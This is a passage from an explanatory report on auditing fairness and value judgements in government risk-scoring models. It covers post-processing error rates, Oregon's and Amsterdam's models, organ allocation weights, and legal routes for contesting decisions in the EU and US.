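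The searches still reduced the average gap on the income data, by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points. Predictions also improved for the random forests but got worse for the logistic regression models. On the German data, the searches did not reliably reduce the gap. A developer who searches honestly may therefore reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and an auditor should not treat that rejection alone as evidence of bad faith.

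The opposite mistake is to choose a model that only looks fairer. Suppose the contractor trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 30 points, and tests each on a separate sample the size of the county's table. By chance alone, the smallest measured gap would be about 20 points. Testing all the models on the same sample would reduce this effect, but not remove it. In the table of candidates, Model 2's advantage depends on finding ten more people in group B, so the auditor should confirm it on files not used to train or choose the model.

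With enough freedom, someone can exploit this problem deliberately by building a model that memorises the people in two datasets, so that it has perfect accuracy on one and no disparity on the other. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory model by how it can reasonably be expected to perform on new people. They also warn that a critic who already has data from a model's use can pick an alternative that nobody could have identified before launch. To be fair to the developer, an auditor can judge the original search on the data available then, and use all the data to decide whether the county should switch now.

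### Changing decisions without retraining

A county that cannot retrain its model can still use post-processing. The best-known method, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), equalises both error rates by applying different rules to each group and, where necessary, choosing some people at random.

In the county, group A has too many false positives and group B too many false negatives. The county can therefore flag only a share *a* of group A's high scorers, and add a share *b* of group B's low scorers to the high scorers it already flags. For the error rates to match, two equations must hold:

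- False positive rates: 0.4*a* = 0.1 + 0.9*b*
- False negative rates: 1 − 0.9*a* = 0.4 − 0.4*b*

The solution is *a* = 10/13 and *b* = 3/13. Both groups then have false positive and false negative rates of 4/13, or about 31%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 800 | 846 |
| People in need found | 480 | 415 |
| False positive rate (A, B) | 40%, 10% | 31%, 31% |
| False negative rate (A, B) | 10%, 40% | 31%, 31% |
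| Positive predictive value (A, B) | 60%, 60% | 60%, 36% |

The county makes 46 more visits and finds 65 fewer people. No other rule based on these two scores could keep error rates equal and find more people without also making more unnecessary visits.

In group A, about 138 high scorers lose their visits, including 83 people in need. The county judges that matching group B's error rates is worth leaving those 83 people without help. In group B, it visits about 185 low scorers and finds 18 people in need, so only 36% of the people flagged in that group are now in need.

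The threshold is now effectively 60% in group A and 10% in group B, which implies that failing to visit someone who needed it is two-thirds as bad as an unnecessary visit in group A and nine times as bad in group B. The county would have to justify that difference to a resident of group A who scored 60% and got no visit.

That resident could also object to the lottery, since a neighbour in the same group with an identical file may have been luckier. Choosing at random treats people with the same score as having equal claims. Some people would find that fair, and others would want a person to look at the files.

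If the visitor is a nurse, the county may care only about false negatives, so equalising both error rates may be the wrong aim. The county could keep every visit in group A and lower group B's false negative rate to 10% by visiting 600 of group B's low scorers. It would find 60 more people but need staff for 1,400 visits.

### Oregon's trade-off curves

Oregon's child welfare agency showed how to present such a choice to decision-makers. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (Purdy and Glass, 2020), by two of the agency's researchers, describes a model for children in state care who might return to their families. The model predicts whether a child who returns home will be back in care within a year, which happened after 17% of returns. Three thresholds divide the predictions into four risk levels.

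When the same thresholds applied to everyone, error rates differed between racial groups. At the middle threshold, 34% of Black children whose return would have succeeded got one of the two higher risk levels, compared with 21% of children in a combined Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian group. The agency's working group, which included caseworkers and current and former foster youth, wanted equal error rates. It would not accept a lottery, so Purdy and Glass looked for separate thresholds for each racial group that would bring the rates closer together.

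They measured fairness by comparing the two groups with the most unequal error rates and dividing the lower rate by the higher. A value of 1 means equal rates, and the figures above give 0.61. For each threshold, a computer then minimised:

(1 − *w*) × (1 − fairness) + *w* × share of risk levels changed

The weight *w* represents how much the agency wants to keep the original risk levels. When *w* is 0, the calculation considers only fairness, and when it is 1, the risk levels stay the same. Purdy and Glass ran the calculation for 101 values of *w* and plotted fairness against the share of risk levels that would change. Fairness kept improving until nearly 5% of the levels had changed. The agency chose the fairest option because even that option changed so few levels.

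Fairness rose from 0.61 to 0.82 at the middle threshold and from 0.59 to 0.87 at the highest. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Performance worsened most at the lowest threshold, where the false positive rate rose from 62% to 64%. The results may be worse on new data, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same data.

The new middle threshold was 14.6% for Black children and 11% for the combined group, so a Black child needed a higher predicted risk to get a higher risk level. Purdy and Glass defend this as serving the agency's commitment to equity, and argue that methods that avoid explicit group thresholds often treat groups differently in less visible ways. They acknowledge that the same risk level now means different risks for different groups. Staff who know this may start taking race into account when they read the risk level, and the researchers hoped that training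 would address this.

A curve like Oregon's is useful because it shows decision-makers the options before they choose one. But it counts all changes equally, whether a change spares a family needless scrutiny or leaves a child's danger undetected. An auditor who draws such a curve should also list how many people each option helps and harms.

### Six methods at an Ontario college

Post-processing can also make a disparity worse. In September 2026, McConvey and colleagues published a test of six post-processing methods using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college buys software that predicts which new students are at risk of not finishing, and advisers contact those it flags. The college cannot change the model, so the researchers built their own version and adjusted only its results. They set aside the records of 42,138 students to test the methods.

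They count a prediction of success as positive, so a struggling student whom the model misses is a false positive in their tables, not a false negative.

The methods mostly replaced some errors with others. One aimed to recognise successful men and women equally often, and did so by predicting success for almost everybody. As a result, it missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. Another flagged equal shares of men and women, but it flagged about half of all students. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students. Two other methods barely changed anything.

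The remaining two methods widened the gap between Canadian and international students. Before any adjustment, the model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of Canadian ones. The researchers' versions of both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, so they favoured international students, who were fewer. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 96%. The other raised the international rate only slightly but lowered the Canadian rate to 71%.

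Whether this "favoured" international students depends on what happens to students who are flagged. International students became less likely to suffer the stigma of being labelled at risk. But after the first method's 706 changes, the model missed 77% of the international students who were struggling, up from 56%. If being flagged leads to useful help from advisers, the correction harmed the students it was supposed to benefit.

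The researchers then redefined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest predicted success rate. One method narrowed the gap from 16 points to 9 but missed more struggling domestic students. The other changed nothing, because it was designed on the assumption that the disadvantaged group would be small. A college using such software should therefore find out how the disadvantaged group is defined. It should also check both the fairness score and the number of students who lose an adviser's attention.

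McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the measures on an institution's dashboard improve but students' actual burdens do not. Their results come from one college and a replica of its model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the assumption that the smaller group is the worse-off one could cause the same mistake wherever it is false.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

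Amsterdam changed its Smart Check model before using it on real cases, then found that the improvement did not last. The city wanted the model to select fewer welfare applications for investigation while finding more that contained errors. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a false positive could be distressing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the case using the city's documents and tests that the newsroom designed. For privacy reasons, the city ran the tests itself and returned only totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

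The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports compared its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants before the city made any correction:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 40% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |

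The model was worse for Dutch applicants on the second measure and worse for non-Dutch applicants on the others. The city chose the last measure, the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the second measure as too focused on efficiency.

The city's definition differs from equalising false positive rates because it divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. In these figures, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had applications that did not need investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would meet the city's definition, but it would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants whose applications did not need investigating and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

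In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

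The city then retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Among applications labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. Among the rest, it did the reverse. This nearly removed the difference in false positive share between the two groups. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for that gap.

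According to Lighthouse Reports, the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, slightly later than the dates in the city's Algorithm Register entry. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, although the earlier version had wrongly flagged men more often. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

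The threshold probably explains some of the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If those shares were 50% and 7%, and nothing else differed, someone with a score of 56% would have an actual risk of about 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test, or the correction may have fitted the old data too closely. Chance could also have contributed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but that gap could easily arise by chance. An auditor would need the actual counts and confidence intervals for the error rates before concluding that the model had become biased against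 women.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Some of the team wanted about another year to test and improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

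Stopping the pilot returned the decisions to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a choice. The city promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

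## Deciding who has the authority to choose the values

The official who stopped Smart Check was in charge of social affairs in Amsterdam, so residents knew who had made the decision. Many choices in a risk model have no official publicly responsible for them. An auditor may find that a programmer set the home-visit county's threshold at 60% without learning whether the programmer had the authority to do so.

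### Who could choose

Developers and vendors know best what a model can do, and a contractor with forty customers may have seen a threshold fail elsewhere. But the contractor's settings can become policy if nobody changes them, even though nobody elected the contractor and residents cannot demand its reasons. For example, Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, had a default confidence threshold of 80%. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) reports that ACLU researchers who kept this default wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests. Amazon recommended a threshold of at least 99% for many police uses, but a police force that kept the default would have accepted far more false matches.

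The agency that uses the model has a better claim, because it is legally responsible for the service and its managers answer to elected officials. But it also has its own interests, such as staying within budget, and may not understand what it has bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County supplied its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve.

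Expert committees can predict the consequences of a rule and spend months on hard cases. A transplant surgeon may know that one patient will probably live five years longer than another after an operation, but can't determine from that alone whether the extra years justify passing over someone who will die sooner without the operation.

Legislatures have the strongest democratic mandate, but they write general rules. A law that requires a county to help "those in need" does not set a threshold. Courts can protect a minority from a majority, but they depend on someone bringing a case and on the evidence that person can obtain.

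The people affected suffer the consequences of the model's errors and often know things that officials don't. But they have a personal stake and may disagree with one another. A resident whom the county wrongly investigated may want a higher threshold, while one whose case it missed may want a lower one. Members of the general public pay for the service and might need it one day, but most will never experience the model's mistakes.

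No single group has a good claim to make every choice. An elected body is best placed to decide what a service is for and whether some groups deserve priority. Once developers and experts have shown what each option would do and the people affected have given their views, the agency can then set the cost ratio and publish its reasons. This arrangement fails if nobody notices that a technical setting is a value judgement, which is especially likely when an agency buys its model.

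### When buying a model makes policy

Government agencies often buy AI tools from commercial vendors. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Eslami and colleagues, 2024) quotes a US senator's statement that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools this way. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* says that some local purchases may get little scrutiny because they bypass the usual invitation to bid.

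Mulligan and Bamberger argue that an agency that buys a model can hand policy decisions to the vendor without giving the reasons that public law demands. When a US federal agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. Purchasing rules have other aims, such as a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Federal law also exempts contracts from the duty to consult the public. An agency can therefore adopt a policy built into a model's design without anyone having debated it.

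Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after considering his COMPAS risk score. Loomis objected that the score took gender into account. The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with a norm group of the same gender, but the courts never established exactly how it used gender. When Loomis asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government conceded that the use of gender at sentencing raised "a serious constitutional question", but advised the Court not to take the case, partly because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". The Court declined to hear it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the use of gender.

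Agencies can reply that they have always delegated technical detail. No agency could hold a hearing on every parameter, and many lack the staff to assess a single parameter. Mulligan and Bamberger report that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, has described its use of predictive models as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback. They accept that some systems, such as those that monitor computer security, are internal management.

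They propose two tests for the rest, drawn from how courts treat ordinary rules. The first is whether a choice limits what the agency's staff can decide later. In 1974 a federal appeals court considered parole guidelines that set a range of months in prison based on the severity of the offence and a "salient factor score". The court held that the public should have had a chance to comment because the formula had such a large effect on decisions, but it did not call the guidelines unfair.

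The second test is whether someone chose one way of implementing a law when neither the law nor technical knowledge required it. In 1996 another appeals court rejected an internal memo requiring eight-foot fences around dangerous animals, because the published rule said only that fences had to be suitable. A 1990 ruling concerned something even closer to a cost ratio. The court told a mine safety agency to reconsider its decision on carbon monoxide monitors because the agency had analysed false negatives and ignored false positives.

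By these tests, the county could let its contractor choose the programming language but not the threshold. The argument is weaker where staff can ignore the score, as caseworkers in Douglas County mostly did, than where a high score triggers an investigation by default. These rulings also concern federal agencies, so a county would have to check its own state's law. But an agency can't justify leaving choices to a contractor by calling them technical details if it never asked which ones were technical.

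### What public reason rules out

Even if the right body chooses the values and gives its reasons, people may reject those reasons. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) applies the ideal of public reason, from political philosophy, to this problem. Under this ideal, those who impose a rule on others must justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept, even though they disagree about religion and many other things.

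Public reason would exclude some justifications. The county could not justify putting churchgoers first by saying that officials believed God favoured them. Nor could it defend a decision by saying only that a neural network had produced it. Public reason also restricts complaints. In one of Binns's examples, landlords have favoured tenants of a particular religion, and a new scoring system removes the advantage. Those tenants may find it harder to get a home, but they cannot reasonably demand the old preference back.

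Binns defends this against the possible objection that it is redundant because discrimination law already rules out many such reasons. Binns argues that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that having to justify a particular system makes its owner state the system's goals and limits.

Public reason is easier to use for ruling out bad reasons than for choosing between good ones. One official may think that missing a person in need is twice as bad as an unnecessary visit, and another may think it five times as bad. Both can appeal to widely shared concerns about suffering, privacy and public money, so someone still has to choose the ratio. Philosophers also disagree about which principles all reasonable people share, and Binns does not try to settle that question.

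### Asking people to choose

One way to put a number on a value is to survey people with forced choices, where they must give up one good thing to get another. The survey of Mexican residents about anti-poverty payments worked this way. The answers can depend heavily on who takes part.

Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose whether a human official or an AI system should decide a claim for welfare benefits. The official would take longer, for example eight weeks, but the AI system would carry a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim. Many people accepted a small loss of accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than others to let AI decide.

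The researchers also asked each group to predict the other's answers. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. An official who tries to imagine a claimant's view may make the same mistake. Asking claimants directly avoids it, though an agency can still overrule them, as Amsterdam did when welfare recipients objected to Smart Check.

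A hypothetical right to appeal to a human made recipients only slightly more trusting. Many UK participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI would be just as fast and accurate. Because some participants also objected to AI itself, an auditor who used the survey to calculate how many weeks of waiting are worth one wrongful rejection would get a misleading answer.

### How the US set priorities for donor organs

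The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donor organs in the US, has used pairwise comparison. Participants see two considerations at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A standard calculation then turns the answers into weights. If someone considers urgency three times as important as survival, and survival twice as important as distance, the weights are in the ratio 6:2:1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%.

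In 2020, 196 people compared six considerations for allocating lungs, taking eight minutes on average. Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that 44% of them worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included recipients' relatives. The table shows how different groups divided priority between urgency (the risk of dying on the waiting list) and survival after a transplant. It omits the other four considerations.

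| | Urgency | Survival after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Score in use in 2020 | 67% | 33% |
| OPTN's expert lung committee | 73% | 27% |
| Transplant hospital professionals | 56% | 44% |
| General public | 36% | 64% |
| Score introduced in 2023 | 50% | 50% |

The public nearly reversed the existing balance, while the committee leaned further towards urgency. The 2023 score fell between them, but the comparison exercise did not determine it. Alcorn told the committee that the results were not a public opinion survey. The committee was to consider them alongside its own priorities, the law and an analysis of past allocations. According to Valapour, the committee also asked for further analysis of how different weights on urgency and survival would affect patients. The new score counts expected survival over five years, whereas the exercise asked about one year, which some participants thought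 too short.

The analysis of past allocations shows how much a factor's weight depends on the range of values being compared. It gave distance from the donor hospital a weight of 81% because it compared a candidate at the hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Suppose a rule gives up to 10 points for urgency and subtracts one point for every 100 miles. If candidates can be up to 4,400 miles away, distance accounts for 44 of 54 points, or 81%. If they can be at most 500 miles away, distance accounts for 5 of 15 points under the same rule, or 33%.

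A similar exercise for kidneys in 2022 had 431 participants. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reports that they compared descriptions of patients, such as someone who had waited 10 to 15 years and someone a short drive from the donor hospital. Four days in, the organisers clarified that the nearby patient was being compared with one so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. Earlier participants may have pictured a shorter journey and given distance less weight.

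About 65% of the participants worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients and 1% were members of the general public or "other". The network published the overall results and a second version that weighted six groups equally, which gave about four members of the public as much influence as about 280 hospital professionals. Both versions involve a value judgement about how much each group's opinion should count.

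*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes how researchers later simulated 50,000 possible kidney policies and built a website where committee members could explore them. But the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, has since told the network to pause related work on such scores, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review*. The pause appears to include work on kidney scores.

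The lung weights have changed again. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early studies of the 2023 score found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But in October 2025, HRSA linked the score to a rise in lungs going to patients out of the official order. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the network's board responded with emergency changes that took effect before the public could comment. The weights for urgency and survival each fell from 25% to 23.61% of the total score.

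The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) published a letter in which patient groups objected that the board appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous recommendations, and asked how the board had used expert advice and clinical evidence. AST (2021), a professional society for transplantation, had already asked the network to clarify how it would change the weights once the new system was in place.

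### Community auditors, juries and panels

Ordinary people can also examine a model without setting its weights. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to assess government AI systems across 13 scenarios, such as allocating public housing and detecting immigration fraud. Each person assessed up to three scenarios, rating how risky a mistake would be and naming the groups it might harm.

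Participants gave higher ratings to systems the researchers had judged more harmful, though the effect was small (0.14 points on a five-point scale for each point of severity). In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one group the researchers expected, but on average they named only about half of the expected groups. They often missed parents and older or younger people. These results measure agreement with the researchers, who might have overlooked someone themselves.

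The participants were online survey workers, and few probably had a personal stake in the systems. They had watched a video about AI bias and seen sample answers from a fictional social worker concerned about housing and jobs, which may have steered them towards similar concerns. Their answers also depended on wording. About 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet 49.5% agreed that algorithms should "focus only on their main goals" and not consider those needs or well-being, so at least 39% must have agreed with both statements.

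Jackson and colleagues found no significant link between people's demographics and their risk ratings. They suggest that public involvement should focus more on discussion than on demographic balance. The Max Planck results are a reason for caution, because people may agree that a wrongful rejection is serious but disagree about whether to risk it for a faster decision, especially if only some of them could be rejected.

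Nobody in either study discussed their answers with other participants. In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the population spends several days hearing evidence, questioning experts and trying to agree on a recommendation. Jurors have time to learn what a false negative rate is, and they can reject the options on offer. A county jury might propose sending a letter to people with mid-range scores instead of choosing between a visit and nothing. But a jury of 15 people may include only one or two who have ever needed the service, and the choice of witnesses can influence the recommendation.

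Members of a stakeholder panel are instead chosen for their connection to the service. Oregon's child welfare agency chose members this way for the working group that refused to equalise error rates by lottery. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) offers panels a diagram that places conflicting values opposite each other, to help members see what they would have to give up. A panel's weakness is that whoever chooses its members can largely determine its conclusions.

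### When people disagree

Each of these methods has to turn many opinions into one rule, and a vote can favour a rule that burdens a minority. Suppose 20% of a county's residents receive benefits, about the same share as in the US survey. If 60% of other residents and 20% of recipients vote to accept more wrongful rejections in exchange for faster decisions, the proposal wins with 52% of the vote, even though 80% of recipients oppose it.

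Averaging can produce a rule that nobody supports. In the lung exercise, both the patients and the hospital professionals included people who strongly favoured urgency and people who strongly favoured survival, but the averages showed only a moderate preference. If half of a group considers urgency nine times as important as survival and the other half believes the reverse, averaging gives the two equal weight, though no participant thinks they are equally important.

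The result also depends on what the agency averages. Suppose half of a panel would visit anyone with a risk of at least 10% and the other half would require 60%. The average threshold is 35%. But a 10% threshold implies that missing a person is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, while a 60% threshold implies that it is only two-thirds as bad. The average of these ratios is about 4.8, which gives a threshold of about 17%. A resident with a 25% risk would get a visit if the agency averaged the ratios, but not if it averaged the thresholds.

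An agency should therefore publish the range of participants' answers before it combines them, with a separate range for the people whom errors would harm. It can also set limits that no majority may override, such as a maximum rate of wrongful rejections. If it still uses an average, it should ask participants whether they could accept the resulting rule.

### A test of mandate

For each value judgement, an auditor can ask who made it, what authority they had, which alternatives they knew about, and how it can be revised. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) proposes a similar set of questions that also covers who controls the system and who bears the consequences of its errors. The table applies the first four questions to one possible history of the county's threshold and to the emergency change in lung weights.

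| Question | County's threshold | Lung weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose? | The contractor's programmer | The network's board |
| With what mandate? | A contract to supply software | The board's power to act in an emergency |
| Knowing which alternatives? | None on record | At least the existing weights and the committee's recommendations |
| With what means of revision? | A contract amendment, at extra cost | Public comment within six months, then the normal policy process |

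The lung board had formal authority, so the dispute is mainly about its reasons for rejecting expert advice. The county's problem is more basic because nobody with authority over the service chose the threshold. A consultation alone would not fix this, since the auditor would still have to ask whom the participants represented and whether anyone had to respond to them. Revision should also be practical. A scheduled review, such as the UK's review of its score for donor livers, is more useful than a right to renegotiate a contract that the county cannot afford to reopen.

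The 60% threshold may still be right even though it fails the test. The county's elected board could compare it with several others by how many people each would miss and how many unnecessary visits each would cause, then adopt one with written reasons and a review date. If the board keeps 60%, the same people will get visits, but residents will know that the board has to justify the threshold.

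## Contesting a value judgement once it has been found

If the county's board keeps the 60% threshold, a resident's options for contesting it depend on what they think went wrong.

Suppose a clerk left last year's hospital stay out of one resident's file, so the model put their risk of emergency admission at 10%. When the resident contests this result and the county corrects the file, the score rises to 60% and the nurse visits. Another resident, who is housebound and lonely but has never been to hospital, also scored 10%, and their file is accurate. Since there is no error to correct, they have to contest the rule that visits depend on the risk of emergency admission.

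Most legal remedies are better suited to correcting a resident's record than to challenging what a model counts. Courts and appeal officers usually decide one person's case at a time, and it is easier to prove that a record is wrong than that a model counts the wrong thing. Individual appeals also work badly against a ranking. If a county has staff for only 800 visits, each successful appeal takes a visit from somebody else, who may only have been less able to appeal.

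| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and review (EU) | The person scored | That a score largely or partly decided their case, depending on the law | Usually one decision |
| Due process (US) | Someone who loses liberty, or a job or benefit they have a legal claim to | That they had no fair chance to challenge the decision, or that it was arbitrary | Usually the procedure, occasionally the formula |
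| Discrimination law | Members of the disadvantaged group, or sometimes only a regulator | A heavier burden on a protected group and, in many cases, a workable alternative | The rule |
| Administrative law | People affected and, in some countries, associations | That the agency skipped a required step, gave poor reasons or let someone else decide | The rule, though the agency may adopt it again |
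| Complaint to a regulator | Almost anyone | Enough to justify an investigation | The rule, if the regulator acts |

### Explanation and review in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the decision.

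The word "solely" seemed to exclude most risk scores, because a person usually makes the final decision. But in the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted her data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. Without the ruling, she could have been left with no explanation, since the bank made the decision but only SCHUFA could explain the score.

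The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025) settled what people can find out about an automated decision against them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used the data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

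For the lonely resident, that explanation might be "one hospital stay would have raised your score to 60%". The resident would learn that admissions matter, but not why the county chose to predict them. Such explanations may still help, because an organisation that collected a hundred of them could work out much of the rule.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on most kinds of high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed. It is unclear whether the article applies yet. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted this year postponed the rules in Chapter III that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in another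 chapter, so on a plain reading it applies now. An agency could argue that it has no high-risk system until the classification rules apply in December 2027. The amendment also postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in their case, so someone with a right to an explanation may not know to ask for one.

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Negotiations were still going on in May 2026, when the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated another revised text (*Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

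### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property, and property can include a benefit the person is legally entitled to. A resident whom the home-visit county never visits probably has no right to such a procedure, because nobody was legally entitled to a visit.

Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who objected to COMPAS's use of gender, did have a claim. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the developer kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the listed questions and answers for mistakes. That check could have caught a miscount of his arrests, but it could not address his objection to the use of gender. The court rejected that objection separately, reasoning that using gender made the scores more accurate.

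The court upheld the sentence but required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including that the developer does not disclose how it weights the factors and that some studies have questioned whether the scores treat minority offenders fairly. It also said that a score must not determine a sentence. These requirements changed the procedure but left the choices built into COMPAS as they were.

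A 2017 case about teachers in Houston ended in much the same way. The school district used a private company's scores, based on pupils' test results, when deciding whom to dismiss. A federal judge let the teachers' procedural claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, but rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. The judge also noted that correcting one teacher's score could mean rerunning the whole analysis and changing other teachers' scores. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

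A due process challenge can sometimes succeed against the formula itself. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), adults with developmental disabilities challenged the tool that Idaho used to set their care budgets. The state had at first treated the formula as a trade secret. Once experts could examine it, they found serious problems with its data. A federal judge held that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, and the state had to fix it. The claimants won because the formula estimated costs badly, and it would have been much harder to challenge a formula that accurately reproduced an ungenerous budget policy.

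### Discrimination law

Discrimination law is better suited to contesting a rule, because a disparate impact claim is about a policy's effect on a group, and the claimant doesn't have to find a mistake in anyone's file. An auditor's search may also produce a less discriminatory alternative model, which can defeat the defence that the policy was necessary. In the county, group B would bring the claim if the visitor is a nurse, and group A would bring it if the visitor is an inspector.

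One successful challenge concerned SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants for landlords. Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers argued that the score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, which would have paid most of their rent. In a 2024 settlement, SafeRent paid about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validated the score. No court decided whether the original scoring was lawful.

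US federal agencies have since stopped supporting such claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Private claimants can still sue under Title VI, but only for intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and an auditor who has measured a model's effects will rarely have evidence of intent.

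Private parties can still sue over disparate impact in jobs and housing, and some states have their own laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a company supplying software to screen job applicants could be liable as the employers' agent. The next year, the judge allowed an age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. A vendor that makes a value judgement for hundreds of customers may therefore itself have to defend that judgement.

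### Administrative law

Courts can also set aside a public agency's rule because of how the agency made it. Mulligan and Bamberger give examples of this, such as the parole guidelines adopted without public comment. The claimant must show that the agency ignored a required procedure, failed to give adequate reasons, overlooked something important or handed its decision to someone without the authority to make it. In the case of the home-visit county, the audit's finding that a contractor's programmer chose the threshold may be more useful to a claimant than any error rate.

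In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement about how many hours of home care disabled people should receive with an algorithm, and many people lost hours. They sued, and in 2018 a state judge invalidated the rule because the human services department had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling helped everyone whose hours depended on the algorithm. But it did not establish how much care anyone needed, and an agency that loses on procedural grounds can usually adopt the same rule again after a proper consultation.

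### The complaints about Allegheny's tool

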